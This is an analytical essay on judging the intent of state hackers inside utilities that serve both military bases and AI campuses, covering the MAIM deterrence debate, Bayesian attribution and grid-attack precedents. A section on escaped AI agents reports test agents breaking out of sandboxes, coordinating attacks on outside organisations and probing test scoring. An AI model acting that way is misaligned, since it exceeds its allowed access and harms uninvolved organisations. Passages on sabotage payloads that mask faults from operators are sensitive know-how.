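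His essay is about whether a state can understand its rival's AI project, but it also bears on whether the rival can understand the state's hacking. MAIM depends on a great deal of spying, and Arnold points out that the same spying could help a state steal its rival's technology. Each such operation might leave another foothold for the victim to find and interpret. In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one defender of the proposal suggested that stealing a model is arguably a form of sabotage because it reduces the victim's lead. On that view, an intruder who only copied files could already be carrying out an attack.

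### The reply from Hendrycks and Khoja

Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits and which had also published Arnold's essay. They argue that many of the objections apply to any race for superintelligence. In their view, poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make states nervous even if MAIM had never been proposed, and states would then be tempted to attack without agreed rules. They also respond to the RAND researchers' complaint that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive", arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself.

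They also reject the comparison with nuclear retaliation, arguing that a state would sabotage an AI project because it considered the project dangerous, so it wouldn't need to survive a first strike or work out who had attacked it. This is a fair point about the saboteur, but the victim will still want to know who caused the damage and why before deciding how to respond. If the victim gets the motive wrong, it may retaliate for an act of war that its rival did not intend.

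Hendrycks and Khoja argue that an intelligence recursion is specific enough to serve as a red line, and that deterrence often works without precise limits. They cite the American power grid, which no cyberattack has taken down even though the US government has never specified exactly what would trigger retaliation.

The example also raises a problem for MAIM. If vague threats have kept China from attacking the grid, they should also discourage it from attacking power plants that feed AI clusters, which is a step on MAIM's escalation ladder. But American threats haven't kept Chinese hackers out of utilities. The grid's record suggests that a state can deter an attack without deterring the preparations for it, which are what a defender finds in peacetime.

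The reply is more convincing about states that are determined to race. Even if sabotage couldn't stop such a state, it would have to pay for protection with money it could have spent on research. Other governments would also learn something about its intentions from its refusal to slow down or accept inspections.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney has been more explicit than most critics about how likely he thinks this is. For simplicity, he assumes that the United States leads in AI and China threatens sabotage. He gives about a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance of attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at about 60%. If both held, he thinks there is about a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.

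0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The result, about 25%, is his estimate of the chance that MAIM would restrain American AI. The first two figures alone give a 42% chance that China would both fear American superintelligence and delay it by six months. These are one researcher's judgements, and he presents no data to support the individual numbers.

Delaney is estimating what China would do if the United States were approaching superintelligence, so neither figure is the probability that hackers who broke into a particular utility years earlier did so to sabotage AI. The chance that China has prepared some access for use against AI could be higher than 42%, since states prepare for many attacks they never make. But most utilities don't supply a large AI cluster, so the chance that any given foothold is part of that effort could be much lower.

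Delaney's main reason for not putting his second figure higher is that attacking another country's civilian AI projects would break with existing norms, and Chinese institutions might find it hard to take such a step. He adds that attacks on American soil to damage AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting over Taiwan had already begun.

A Taiwan war would remove some of the political obstacles to sabotaging AI, and Chinese leaders might use the opportunity. An outage at an AI campus during the war might therefore not be part of the war effort. If Chinese leaders wanted to delay American ships and American AI at the same time, the shared substation would be a more attractive target than in peacetime.

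### Restraint and resilience

RAND researchers have proposed ways to reduce the danger without threatening to sabotage AI. Karl Mueller sorts the options into denial, punishment and reassurance in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). Denial means making an attack on AI projects less likely to succeed, punishment means threatening to retaliate, and reassurance means offering a rival something, such as transparency or shared technology, that makes attacking less attractive. Covert sabotage weakens punishment in particular, because a government may not know whom to punish.

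Mazarr combines reassurance with denial in a strategy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small, uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country complete dominance or force another to strike. If he is right, the fear behind MAIM is much less justified, though he admits that leaders might act on it even if it were mistaken.

His strategy has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Washington would improve its intelligence on foreign AI projects and keep investing in its own to avoid falling far behind. Most importantly, it would make American society harder to disrupt by dispersing and protecting AI infrastructure, strengthening cybersecurity, and preparing essential services to keep working in a degraded state.

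The promise would be hard to apply to a break-in at a shared utility. Because it would cover only AI, China could keep it and still have hackers there for use in a war over Taiwan. American officials who found them might still accuse China of breaking the promise. Mazarr thinks promises alone would be too weak to settle the matter because the two governments trust each other so little.

Resilience is easier to apply because it doesn't require the defender to know the intruder's motive. If the utility stored spare transformers and rebuilt its network so that a stolen office password couldn't open a breaker, both the naval base and the AI campus would be safer.

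*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published through RAND in April 2026, also makes resilience central. The strategy draws on developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. It aims to enable the United States to withstand the transition to AGI whatever course it takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It calls for AI infrastructure that can survive disruption and military forces that can counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. A rival that expected American AI to recover quickly from sabotage would have less to gain by attempting it.

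Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, object that a secretive and heavily protected race for superintelligence would cause panic. They advise states not to protect AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Delaney likewise suggests that those who prefer MAIM to an American race should stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what AI companies are doing and disrupt it by hacking instead of with missiles.

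That advice would have Washington tolerate some vulnerability at the campus while trying to remove every Chinese hacker from the network that supplies the base, but it can't do both at a substation the two sites share. No American government would knowingly leave the base exposed for the sake of stability in AI, so the utility would evict the intruders. Beijing might notice that it had also lost a way to stop the campus, but repairs to a town's electricity network would give it less reason to suspect a bid for dominance than a data centre buried under a mountain would.

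## What a defender can see, and what it shows about intent

Before the hypothetical utility evicts its intruder, the engineer can study what he did there. She has logs, a list of the files he copied, the results of tests on what he could reach, and any code he left behind. Ben Buchanan argues that a victim often can't tell from such evidence whether an intruder came to attack, to spy or to defend his own country. Many investigators are more confident, because intruders tend to choose targets and tools that suit their purpose.

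### The cybersecurity dilemma

Buchanan adapted the security dilemma, an older idea from international relations. A state arms to protect itself, its neighbours can't be sure that this is its only purpose, and they arm in response. All of them may end up less safe even though none wanted a war. *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 6* (Nye, Kollars and colleagues, 2018), a set of scholarly reviews of Buchanan's book, traces the idea to John Herz in the 1950s and Robert Jervis in the 1970s.

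Buchanan's *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies this to hacking in three steps. The first is that a government needs to break in well before a targeted attack, even if it only wants a deterrent. The United States appears to have done this. In the Defense One interview *Writing the Rules of Cyberwar*, Buchanan discusses Nitro Zeus, an American plan for cyberattacks on Iran if nuclear negotiations failed. American hackers reportedly prepared for it inside Iranian networks, but the United States never carried it out. If Iranian defenders had found the hackers, they could hardly have known that the attack was only a contingency plan.

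Governments also break into foreign networks for defence. The NSA once gained access to computers that Chinese hackers were using for their intrusions. It learned who the hackers' past victims were, whom they planned to target next and which tools they used. If Beijing had discovered the operation, it could have mistaken it for the start of an attack.

Buchanan argues that every intrusion into an important network is threatening, because an intruder who came for one purpose can quickly turn to another. The hackers who wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, Sony and the Sands casino company needed no more access than an intruder with defensive aims would have had. Intruders can also cause damage by mistake. According to Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked NSA files, Syria lost its internet connection in 2012 because a spying operation went wrong. Buchanan cautions that the details are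 hard to verify.

Since the victim can't observe the intruder's intentions, Buchanan expects its leaders to rely on how much they trust the other government, how important the network is and how dangerous they consider hacking in general. None of this is evidence about that particular intruder. Officials who already expected a war with China would tend to see a break-in at a port as preparation for one, whether or not it was.

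The defensive explanation is weak at the hypothetical utility, because a power company has no hacking tools or war plans for China to discover. It would be more plausible at an AI developer, because a government that feared a rival's AI might break in just to find out how far the work had progressed. The developer would see an intruder in the systems that control its training runs.

American officials have misread intrusions before. In 1998, when tension with Iraq was high, hackers broke into US military computers in a case called Solar Sunrise. Officials feared that Iraq was trying to hinder American deployments, but the hackers were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old doing it for fun. In the late 1990s, Russian hackers copied material from many unclassified American networks. Richard Clarke, a senior national security official, called this pre-war reconnaissance, and the deputy defence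 secretary told Congress that the country was in the middle of a cyber war. The hackers were spying, and no attack followed. Buchanan chose these cases to illustrate his argument, so they show that such mistakes happen but not how often.

The political scientist Jon Lindsay, a reviewer in the roundtable, accepts Buchanan's account of how hackers work but doubts that misreadings are likely to start a war. Victims have usually responded mildly or not at all, and *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* acknowledges that the evidence on the wider question is still thin. Lindsay also argues that even intruders who could do damage have good reason to keep spying quietly while they are learning useful things, because a failed attack would expose their methods and end their access. If Lindsay is right, the engineer shouldn't conclude that the intruder plans an outage just because he could cause one.

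### The objection from targets and tools

Buchanan's argument is most convincing for a single break-in that the victim catches early. Investigators who have followed a group for months, or compared many of its victims, usually know more about its intent.

Robert Lee, the chief executive of Dragos, is among the most confident about intent. In February 2026 he told reporters that Voltzite, Dragos's name for a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon, had taken nothing useful for stealing intellectual property. He said the information it gathered was "only useful for disrupting or causing destruction at those sites", according to press coverage that SoylentNews reposted.

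Lee rightly asks how likely hackers with different purposes would be to take these files. But a thief of trade secrets is easier to rule out than a military spy. His claim also doesn't distinguish between kinds of sabotage, since a relay's settings at a shared substation would help someone cut power to either the naval base or the AI campus. Lee's company sells protection against such intruders, and Rebecca Slayton, another of Buchanan's reviewers, warns that the security industry profits from anxiety about them. Buchanan replies that competing companies often reach the same findings and that some researchers have no profit motive.

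Slayton accepts that offensive and defensive intrusions can be technically identical, but in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* she explains why attackers reveal more as they approach physical damage. Breaking into a network takes general skills, but damaging a machine in a particular way takes knowledge of that machine, which engineers often pass on without writing down. The makers of Stuxnet, for example, needed the detailed settings that controlled pressure in Iran's centrifuges, but Slayton estimates that they delayed Iran's nuclear programme by less than three months.

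A saboteur who wanted to stop an AI project for longer than that would probably have to study the campus's own transformers or cooling system. The machine he chose would be a strong clue to his purpose. Some evidence might lie outside the network, such as an attempt to recruit a cooling engineer or to buy the same model of controller for practice.

### Where the explanations begin to differ

The table follows an intrusion through five stages. An intruder stages a payload by putting it in place before he needs it.

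| Stage | Espionage | War preparation | AI-project sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Stolen password, or a flaw in a firewall or management platform | The same | The same |
| Persistence | Renews access and keeps copying new files | Renews access and does little else | Renews access and does little else |
| Mapping of OT | Copies diagrams and load records, with little reason to test the controls | Tests controls for equipment that serves bases, ports or whole cities | Tests controls for equipment that serves AI campuses, including their cooling |
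| Staged payload | None, or a tool for copying data | Commands to cut power at many sites at once | Commands to damage a campus's transformers or cooling, or to corrupt its training runs |
| Effect | None, except by accident | Outages as American forces begin to move | Damage as an AI project approaches a point that the saboteur fears |

A break-in reveals almost nothing about the intruder's purpose. Several Chinese groups use similar relay networks, according to a joint advisory published through IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre. Lumen's *The Infrastructure Quartermaster* describes a commercial version, which either a spy or a saboteur could have used. Its users could choose ready-made relays or build their own route to a target.

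Prepositioning begins to look different from espionage at the persistence stage, but only slightly, because a patient spy may also do nothing for months. The difference is clearer when an intruder maps the operational technology (OT) and tries passwords on controllers that a spy has no need to operate.

A defender can also distinguish war preparation from AI-project sabotage during mapping if the equipment serves only one kind of customer. An intruder who tests the pumps that cool the AI campus is interested in the campus. At a substation that supplies both the campus and the base, he would behave the same way for either purpose until he staged a payload. Even then, the defender couldn't tell the two purposes apart if the payload only opened the substation's breakers.

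In 2024, CISA and its partners published a detailed account of Volt Typhoon that describes entry, persistence and mapping, but no payload for disrupting equipment. Defenders therefore usually have to judge intent from the stages at which war preparation and AI-project sabotage look most alike.

### How much each indicator is worth

An indicator helps only if it is more common under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio is how many times more common it is. Suppose that 30% of the footholds China kept for sabotaging AI were at utilities that feed AI campuses, compared with 10% of those it kept for war. The ratio would be 3, so finding a foothold at such a utility would triple the odds that China kept it for sabotaging AI rather than for war.

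How much a break-in shows about intent depends on who the site serves. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior Energy Department official, is particularly worried about grids that serve important military bases. Small municipal utilities run some of these grids, sometimes with one person in charge of IT. A puzzling break-in at a small utility may therefore make sense once investigators learn that the utility supplies a base.

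Fitzsimmons also said that the grid's expansion for AI gives adversaries more to attack. That expansion makes an intruder's choice of utility weaker evidence of intent. If the share of footholds at utilities that feed an AI campus rose to 60% for those meant for sabotage and 30% for those meant for war, the ratio would fall from 3:1 to 2:1. The best evidence would come from an intruder who chose one line over another at the same utility, since he could have reached both.

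Intrusions into many different networks seem to point to war preparation rather than AI sabotage, because disrupting a military deployment would require access in many places, whereas most of the largest AI training happens at a few data-centre campuses. But a group may break into many networks because it has many customers. CyberScoop's *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies* reports that QTFY, the hacking group run from Nanjing that serves both China's military and its intelligence agencies, broke into three Energy Department national laboratories and targeted the Federal Reserve. The group's scanning tool processed more than two million tasks on one day in 2024.

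Intent is harder to infer when one group gains access and another uses it. Sylvanite, which Dragos says hands over access to Voltzite, exploits newly disclosed flaws within 48 hours. Its list of victims may therefore show which organisations were slow to update their firewalls, but little about what anyone planned to do to them.

A narrow pattern of intrusions would be more informative about intent than a broad one. If hackers entered only the five utilities that supplied the country's five largest AI campuses, neither chance nor military planning would explain the pattern well.

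A payload may be the best indicator of intent, because someone has to design it for particular equipment. A program that raised the temperature of a cluster's cooling water while showing operators a normal reading would be hard to explain as preparation for delaying ships. But if the military depended on AI models that run at the campus, a war planner would want the same program. A government could also plant a payload to mislead whoever found it. The absence of a payload means much less, since hackers who live off the land can bring one in at the last moment or use the operator's own controls instead.

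Timing is easy to over-interpret. Suppose that tension over Taiwan makes headlines in 20 weeks of a year and major AI announcements come in 25. An intruder who became active in a random week would have a 38% chance of coinciding with tension over Taiwan and a 48% chance of coinciding with an AI announcement. A coincidence of this kind misled officials during Solar Sunrise. Timing is better evidence if the intruder responds repeatedly, for example by renewing his access every time the developer schedules a large training run, and only then.

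The remaining indicator is an intrusion at the AI developer itself. If the hackers in the utility had also broken into the company that trains models at the campus, AI would become a somewhat more likely motive. However, AI developers attract spies whether or not anyone plans sabotage, and a large state can have separate teams inside a developer and a utility. A link between the two intrusions would be much stronger evidence, for instance if the hackers took the campus's electrical drawings from the developer and then looked for the same circuits at the utility. Theft of information on where the developer stores its checkpoints, the saved copies of a training run, would also point towards sabotage, because a saboteur would need to know whether the run could continue elsewhere.

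### A worked example

The following calculation combines two of these indicators. All its numbers are invented. It assumes that a foothold serves either war preparation or AI-project sabotage.

An analyst starts with prior odds, her estimate before she considers the new evidence. She thinks a Chinese foothold is 20 times as likely to be for war preparation as for sabotaging AI projects, so out of 1,050 footholds, she would expect 1,000 to be for war and 50 for sabotaging AI.

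She then learns that the foothold is at a utility that feeds an AI campus. With the shares used above, 100 of the 1,000 war footholds and 15 of the 50 sabotage footholds would be at such utilities. War preparation accounts for 100 of those 115, or 87%. The location triples the odds of sabotage, but sabotage is still unlikely because there were so many more war footholds to begin with.

Next, the engineer finds a payload designed for the cluster. Suppose hackers would have left one at 1 of the 100 war footholds and at 3 of the 15 sabotage footholds. A payload is then 20 times as likely at a sabotage foothold (20%) as at a war foothold (1%). Only four of the imagined footholds fit all the evidence, and one of them is for war, so the probability of war preparation has fallen to 25%.

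The general rule is to multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each new piece of evidence:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

| Evidence | Odds, war preparation to AI-project sabotage | Probability of war preparation |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the prior | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Access at a utility that feeds an AI campus | 20 to 3 | 87% |
| The same, with a payload specific to the cluster | 20 to 60 | 25% |
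| All the same evidence, with a prior of 100 to 1 | 100 to 60 | About 62% |

In the last row, a Taiwan crisis has raised the analyst's prior odds to 100 to 1. The evidence is unchanged, but war preparation is again the more likely explanation. Two competent analysts could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same payload if only one of them was working during a crisis.

The higher prior is easier to justify for a new foothold than for an old one. A crisis that began last week can't explain why someone broke into the utility in 2021, though it may well affect how the people who control the access use it now. An analyst who has already raised the prior because of the crisis would also be counting it twice if she treated the intruder's activity that week as separate evidence of war preparation, unless he was more active than she would expect from the crisis alone.

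### When the assumptions fail

The calculation multiplies the ratios for the location and the payload, which is correct only if the two are independent within each explanation. They may not be, because a payload for the cluster is useful only where the intruder can reach the cluster, so finding one implies a suitable location. If the analyst had estimated the 20 to 1 ratio from footholds in all locations, it would already include the information about location, and multiplying by 3 as well would count that information twice. The correct odds would then be 20 to 20, and the probability of war preparation would be 50%, not 25%.

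Both explanations may also be true, because China could keep one foothold for both purposes. Suppose the prior odds are 20 for war preparation alone, 1 for sabotage alone and 2 for both, and that the evidence from the location and payload is equally likely whether the purpose is sabotage alone or both. That evidence then multiplies the last two figures by 60, giving odds of 20 to 60 to 120. There is a 10% chance that war preparation is the only purpose, but a 70% chance that it is a purpose, either alone or alongside sabotage. An official who heard only that sabotage was now the leading explanation might wrongly stop preparing for an attack on the base.

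Leaving out espionage is a larger problem at the early stages. OODA Loop quotes reporting by David Sanger of The New York Times that Chinese intelligence and military hackers, unlike Russian groups, usually prioritise espionage. If spying and war preparation start out equally likely, and the utility's link to an AI campus doesn't favour either, the odds of spying, war preparation and sabotage after the first piece of evidence are 20:20:3. This lowers the probability of war preparation from 87% to 47%.

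The omission matters much less once the engineer finds the payload, because a spy has little use for one. If a spy is a tenth as likely as a war planner to leave it, the odds become 2 for spying, 20 for war and 60 for sabotage. The probability of war preparation is then 24%, close to the original answer.

The result also depends on the estimate for the payload itself, and there is no public record of such payloads from which to calculate it. If Chinese war planners often wanted to disable AI clusters that the American military used, the ratio might be only 4 to 1. The odds would then be 20 to 12 in favor of war preparation, which is again about 62%, but this time without a crisis. An analyst who writes down her estimates still lets others see which one they dispute.

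### Silent Train's target pattern

The researchers who exposed Silent Train thought its focus on Hawaii, California and Texas was consistent with preparation for a crisis in the Indo-Pacific. According to Help Net Security, they noted that the three states have major military bases, defence contractors, satellite and telecom infrastructure, and logistics networks that support American operations in the region. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also based in California, and OpenAI's Stargate campus is in Abilene, Texas.

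The victims in California and Texas are weak evidence for either explanation, because these are the two most populous states and almost any large hacking campaign would find many victims there. Hawaii is more informative, because hackers who chose victims for their links to AI would have little reason to target it so often. It has less than 0.5% of the US population and no publicly known AI cluster of the size discussed here, but it has the headquarters of US Indo-Pacific Command, which would direct American forces in a war over Taiwan.

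Hawaii would also be a useful place to disrupt communications. UA.News' *US establishes military network monitoring center in Pacific* reports a study's warning that the undersea cables connecting the US mainland, Hawaii and Guam are particularly vulnerable because few alternative routes exist. If hackers disabled equipment at a Hawaiian telecom company, its customers might struggle to reroute their traffic.

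If the hackers had been planning to sabotage AI, they would probably have focused on other states. The two largest AI sites in Epoch AI's November ranking are in Indiana and around Memphis, Tennessee, and northern Virginia has many data centres. Indiana, Tennessee and Virginia are not among the three most frequent targets, although the hackers may still have entered some networks there.

Volt Typhoon's interest in Texas also appears to predate the state's largest AI campus, in Abilene. *Volt Typhoon Is Still Inside US Infrastructure*, a timeline by the security vendor CybelAngel, mentions reports from December 2023, before the campus existed, that the group had targeted Hawaii, Guam, the West Coast and Texas.

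The types of victim suggest a military motive more than an interest in AI, but they also fit espionage. Most victims were government bodies, defence contractors and universities with defence ties, according to The Vanguard USA's summary of press reports. Anonymous officials mentioned Energy Department facilities, which are even harder to interpret because the department's laboratories work on nuclear weapons and also run supercomputers for AI research.

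*Operational Preparation of the Homeland*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, claims that the Chinese campaigns "precisely" follow a plan to delay American forces and erode public confidence. The US states targeted are reasonably good evidence of a plan to delay American forces. They are little evidence of a plan to erode public confidence, since hackers who wanted to frighten Americans could have chosen New York or Chicago over Honolulu.

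Suppose, to use an invented number, that the pattern is five times as likely under war preparation as under AI-project sabotage. The odds that the whole campaign is war preparation would then rise from 20 to 1 to 100 to 1. This update is valid only if the 20 to 1 estimate was not already based on Volt Typhoon's known targets.

Even those higher odds wouldn't establish the purpose of a particular foothold in Texas. If China had 1,000 footholds for war and 10 for sabotaging AI, the 10 would barely affect the national pattern, but one of them might well be at the utility that serves Abilene. A breakdown of intrusions by year and type of victim would be a better test. If intrusions at Texas power companies rose after construction began at Abilene, with no similar rise near the state's military bases, sabotage of AI projects would become a noticeably more likely purpose.

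### Escaped AI agents

In 2026 it also became a realistic possibility that the intruder was an AI agent nobody had sent. AI agents are models that carry out long tasks using software tools. Developers test agents' hacking skills on practice networks, and agents have escaped from these tests and broken into outside systems.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The next month, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR found that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

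Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and tried to hack an Education Department website.

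Nina Kollars, who also reviewed Buchanan's book, raised part of this problem in 2018. She argued that the security dilemma treats states as the only actors, even though a hacking victim may not know whether a state ordered the intrusion, encouraged it or merely benefited from it. One of her examples was Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and video recorders that disrupted internet services in the United States and Europe in 2016. A journalist traced it to a dispute over customers who played Minecraft. An escaped AI agent extends the problem beyond her examples, because even the company running it may not have wanted the break-in.

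An AI agent that escaped from a test might enter a utility to find passwords or computing power, or because it mistook the utility for part of the test. It could use the same stolen accounts and built-in tools as a human hacker. It might try a breaker's controls even if no government wanted to cut the power, so testing OT would be weaker evidence against an innocent explanation.

The age of the foothold would help the engineer. Someone copied her utility's password database last spring and once the year before, which suggests a patient human group far more than an agent that escaped last week. A new intrusion would be harder to judge. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that war preparation starts out 20 times as likely as an escaped agent, and that the intruder tried hundreds of passwords on dozens of machines within an hour. If an escaped agent is 30 times as likely to behave this way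 as hackers preparing for war, the odds of war preparation become 20 to 30, a probability of 40%. But Chinese hackers can run AI agents too. If they often did, an escaped agent might be only 3 times as likely to behave this way, and the probability of war preparation would rise to 87%.

The developer could settle the question much faster from its records of what its agents had been doing than the utility could from its logs. But the developer would have to know to look. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, and OpenAI found only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. During a Taiwan crisis, officials might have to respond before they had such an answer.

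A government could also falsely blame its own hacking on an escaped agent. If American officials found Chinese hackers in the utility's network, Beijing could blame a faulty test at a Chinese AI company and offer that company's logs as proof. Washington would have little reason to trust those logs. If the agent ran on a model that anyone can download, there might be no developer with logs to check.

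## How earlier operations against power grids were read

States have attacked power grids, or reportedly prepared to, often enough to show how well victims and outside investigators can identify an intruder's purpose. They have usually inferred it from a war already under way or learned it from officials who talked to reporters. Code from the victim's machines has rarely been enough to establish it. Iran is the closest precedent for the invented utility's problem, because the United States was reportedly working simultaneously on sabotaging a weapons programme there and on gaining access for use in a war.

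### Stuxnet and Nitro Zeus

Stuxnet sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. Mazetti and Sanger (2016), in *US had cyberattack plan if Iran nuclear dispute led to conflict*, attribute the code to the United States and Israel and report that it damaged 1,000 centrifuges. Neither government has acknowledged it. The attackers could rewrite the programs in the controllers that ran the centrifuges. According to Symantec, a security company that analyzed the code, Stuxnet looked for particular makes of motor drive running at speeds typical of enrichment, then made the motors run too fast or almost stop.

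Iranian engineers reportedly blamed the centrifuge failures caused by Stuxnet on bad parts or their own mistakes. A Belarusian antivirus company found the code in June 2010, when it had probably already done most of its damage. In September the German engineer Ralph Langner recognised it as sabotage aimed at a single site, but he first guessed that the target was the nuclear power station at Bushehr. Symantec worked out the role of the motor drives in November. Specialists who had the code needed about five months to establish what it was for.

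Nitro Zeus, which Buchanan cites, was a US contingency plan for war with Iran. Cyber Command would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid. Thousands of people worked on the plan at its height. An NSA unit was responsible for gaining and keeping access to the networks, and the Americans placed implants that could monitor Iran's activities or, on the president's order, attack its infrastructure. The United States shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear deal. The public learned of it in February 2016, about six years after the planning intensified, from a documentary film and reporting by Mazzetti and Sanger. The White House and the Pentagon declined to comment, so the account depends on unnamed participants.

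American intelligence agencies had a separate plan for Fordo, a smaller enrichment site inside a mountain. Their code would have destroyed the circuits that powered the centrifuges. The president could have ordered this as a covert operation in peacetime, whereas Nitro Zeus was for use in a conflict.

An Iranian engineer who had found Stuxnet in 2009 could have learned, with enough time and help, that someone wanted to stop uranium enrichment. But he would have been wrong to conclude that the Americans had no plans against the rest of the country, because they were preparing Nitro Zeus at about the same time.

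An implant at an Iranian power company would have been harder to interpret, because it could have been used for spying or for attack. Once Stuxnet was public, the engineer would probably have suspected another attempt to sabotage the nuclear programme, especially if the company supplied Natanz. That guess would have been reasonable given Iran's recent experience, but wrong. American officials could make the opposite error at a utility that supplies an AI campus. They have warned for years about preparations for a war over Taiwan, so they could attribute an implant to that motive even if it was meant to sabotage the AI project.

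Tracing the implant to the United States would not have helped the Iranian engineer either, because the same government was behind both plans. Nobody has reported that Iran found any of the Nitro Zeus implants, so how its officials would have reacted is unknown.

In April 2021 saboteurs attacked the power supply of Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. An explosion destroyed the power system that fed the underground centrifuges, according to intelligence officials quoted by The New York Times. Israeli media at first reported a cyberattack. Within a day Iran called it sabotage and blamed Israel. Iran had little reason to mistake the explosion for the start of a wider attack on its grid, because the destroyed equipment served only the enrichment plant.

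### The reported implants in Russia's grid

In June 2019, David Sanger and Nicole Perlroth reported in The New York Times that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware inside Russia's electric grid. Current and former officials told them it was partly a warning and partly preparation for cyberattacks if a major conflict broke out. American hackers had been probing the grid's control systems since at least 2012. Nobody has publicly linked an outage to the malware.

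The warning was a response to Russian intrusions into American utilities. Officials at the National Security Council raised no security objection to the story, and the two reporters thought this might mean that Washington wanted Moscow to notice some of its own intrusions.

President Trump then called the story untrue and "a virtual act of treason". The Kremlin's spokesman said that if the report was accurate, a cyberwar against Russia was a hypothetical possibility. It is not publicly known whether Russian defenders had already found the code or went looking for it afterwards.

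A Russian engineer who found the code would have had more help understanding it than most victims, since American officials had explained its purpose in a newspaper. But he would also have known that the American president denied the code existed. Moscow could have taken the story for a deliberate warning, an unauthorised leak or a bluff, and examining the code could not have shown which it was.

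### Ukraine's blackouts

On 23 December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies for up to six hours. They had been inside the companies' office networks since about the spring of that year. Operators at one company watched a cursor move across a screen and open breakers, so they knew at once it was an attack. Ukraine's security service blamed Russia within days. An American government team published its findings two months later without naming a culprit. In October 2020, the US Justice Department charged officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Security companies call their group Sandworm.

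Observers were less sure why the hackers had attacked. A month earlier, saboteurs had blown up pylons and cut off electricity to Crimea, which Russia had annexed, and the hackers' blackout looked like retaliation. But Kim Zetter pointed out in Wired in 2016 that the hackers had begun their work months before the pylons fell. The break-in therefore could not have been retaliation for the sabotage, though the timing of the blackout might have been.

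The second blackout, on 17 December 2016, cut about a fifth of Kyiv's electricity for roughly an hour. Six months later the security companies ESET and Dragos described the malware, Industroyer, which sent commands to breakers using the grid's own communication protocols. In 2019 Dragos published a more worrying interpretation, in which the hackers had also tried to disable the lines' protective relays, apparently so that operators would damage equipment when they restored the power by hand. The attempt failed because of errors in the code.

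If Dragos is right, analysts took almost three years to realise that a one-hour outage had been a failed attempt to cause lasting damage. A short outage is therefore poor evidence that the attacker wanted only a short one. Officials interpreting a two-hour power cut at a naval base would have to consider whether the attackers had meant to do far more.

In April 2022, six weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's computer emergency response team and ESET found a new version of Industroyer at an energy company. It contained the addresses of the company's equipment and was scheduled to run at a set time. Defenders announced within days that they had stopped it. This is the best public example of a payload that showed what an intruder was about to do, but defenders found it only when the attack was imminent.

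Sandworm succeeded in causing an outage that October. Mandiant, the security firm that investigated, estimated that the hackers had had access to the control system for up to three months. They tripped a substation's breakers through its own control software, then wiped computers on the office network two days later. The outage came on the first day of a wave of Russian missile strikes against Ukrainian power stations and cities. *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, treats the two as coordinated. Mandiant was more cautious, noting that they coincided and that the hackers might have had their tool ready three weeks earlier and waited. Mandiant published its account in November 2023, 13 months after the outage, but the missile strikes had already made Russia's intentions clear to Ukrainians.

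Pleasants, a US Army Reserve officer, argues in the opinion piece *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026) that the same approach would work against AI. In the scenario, an intruder feeds false readings to the software that assigns jobs to an AI cluster's chips, causing the software to overload machines that are already hot. The result would look like an engineering fault. The idea is technically plausible, but Pleasants gives no example of a state doing it, and it only loosely resembles what Sandworm did in Ukraine.

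### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that serves almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson. At the farms, the hackers loaded corrupted software onto controllers or deleted the controllers' files. Grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity.

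The hackers may have been inside the large heat and power plant since March. Someone explored its network that spring, mostly during business hours, and looked especially at machines with "scada" in their names, a common term for industrial control software. In July the intruder copied the password database, and investigators found no further activity until late in the year. CERT Polska could not prove that the same hackers had returned, but it thought the pattern suggested they had.

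Anyone who had found the intruder in July would have seen much the same behaviour as American investigators saw from Volt Typhoon. If the date stamps in the files are genuine, the hackers did not compile the wiper, the program meant to destroy the plant's data, until 26 December, three days before they used it. Its absence in July would therefore not have ruled out a later attack. When security software blocked the wiper on more than 100 machines, the hackers compiled a modified version that afternoon.

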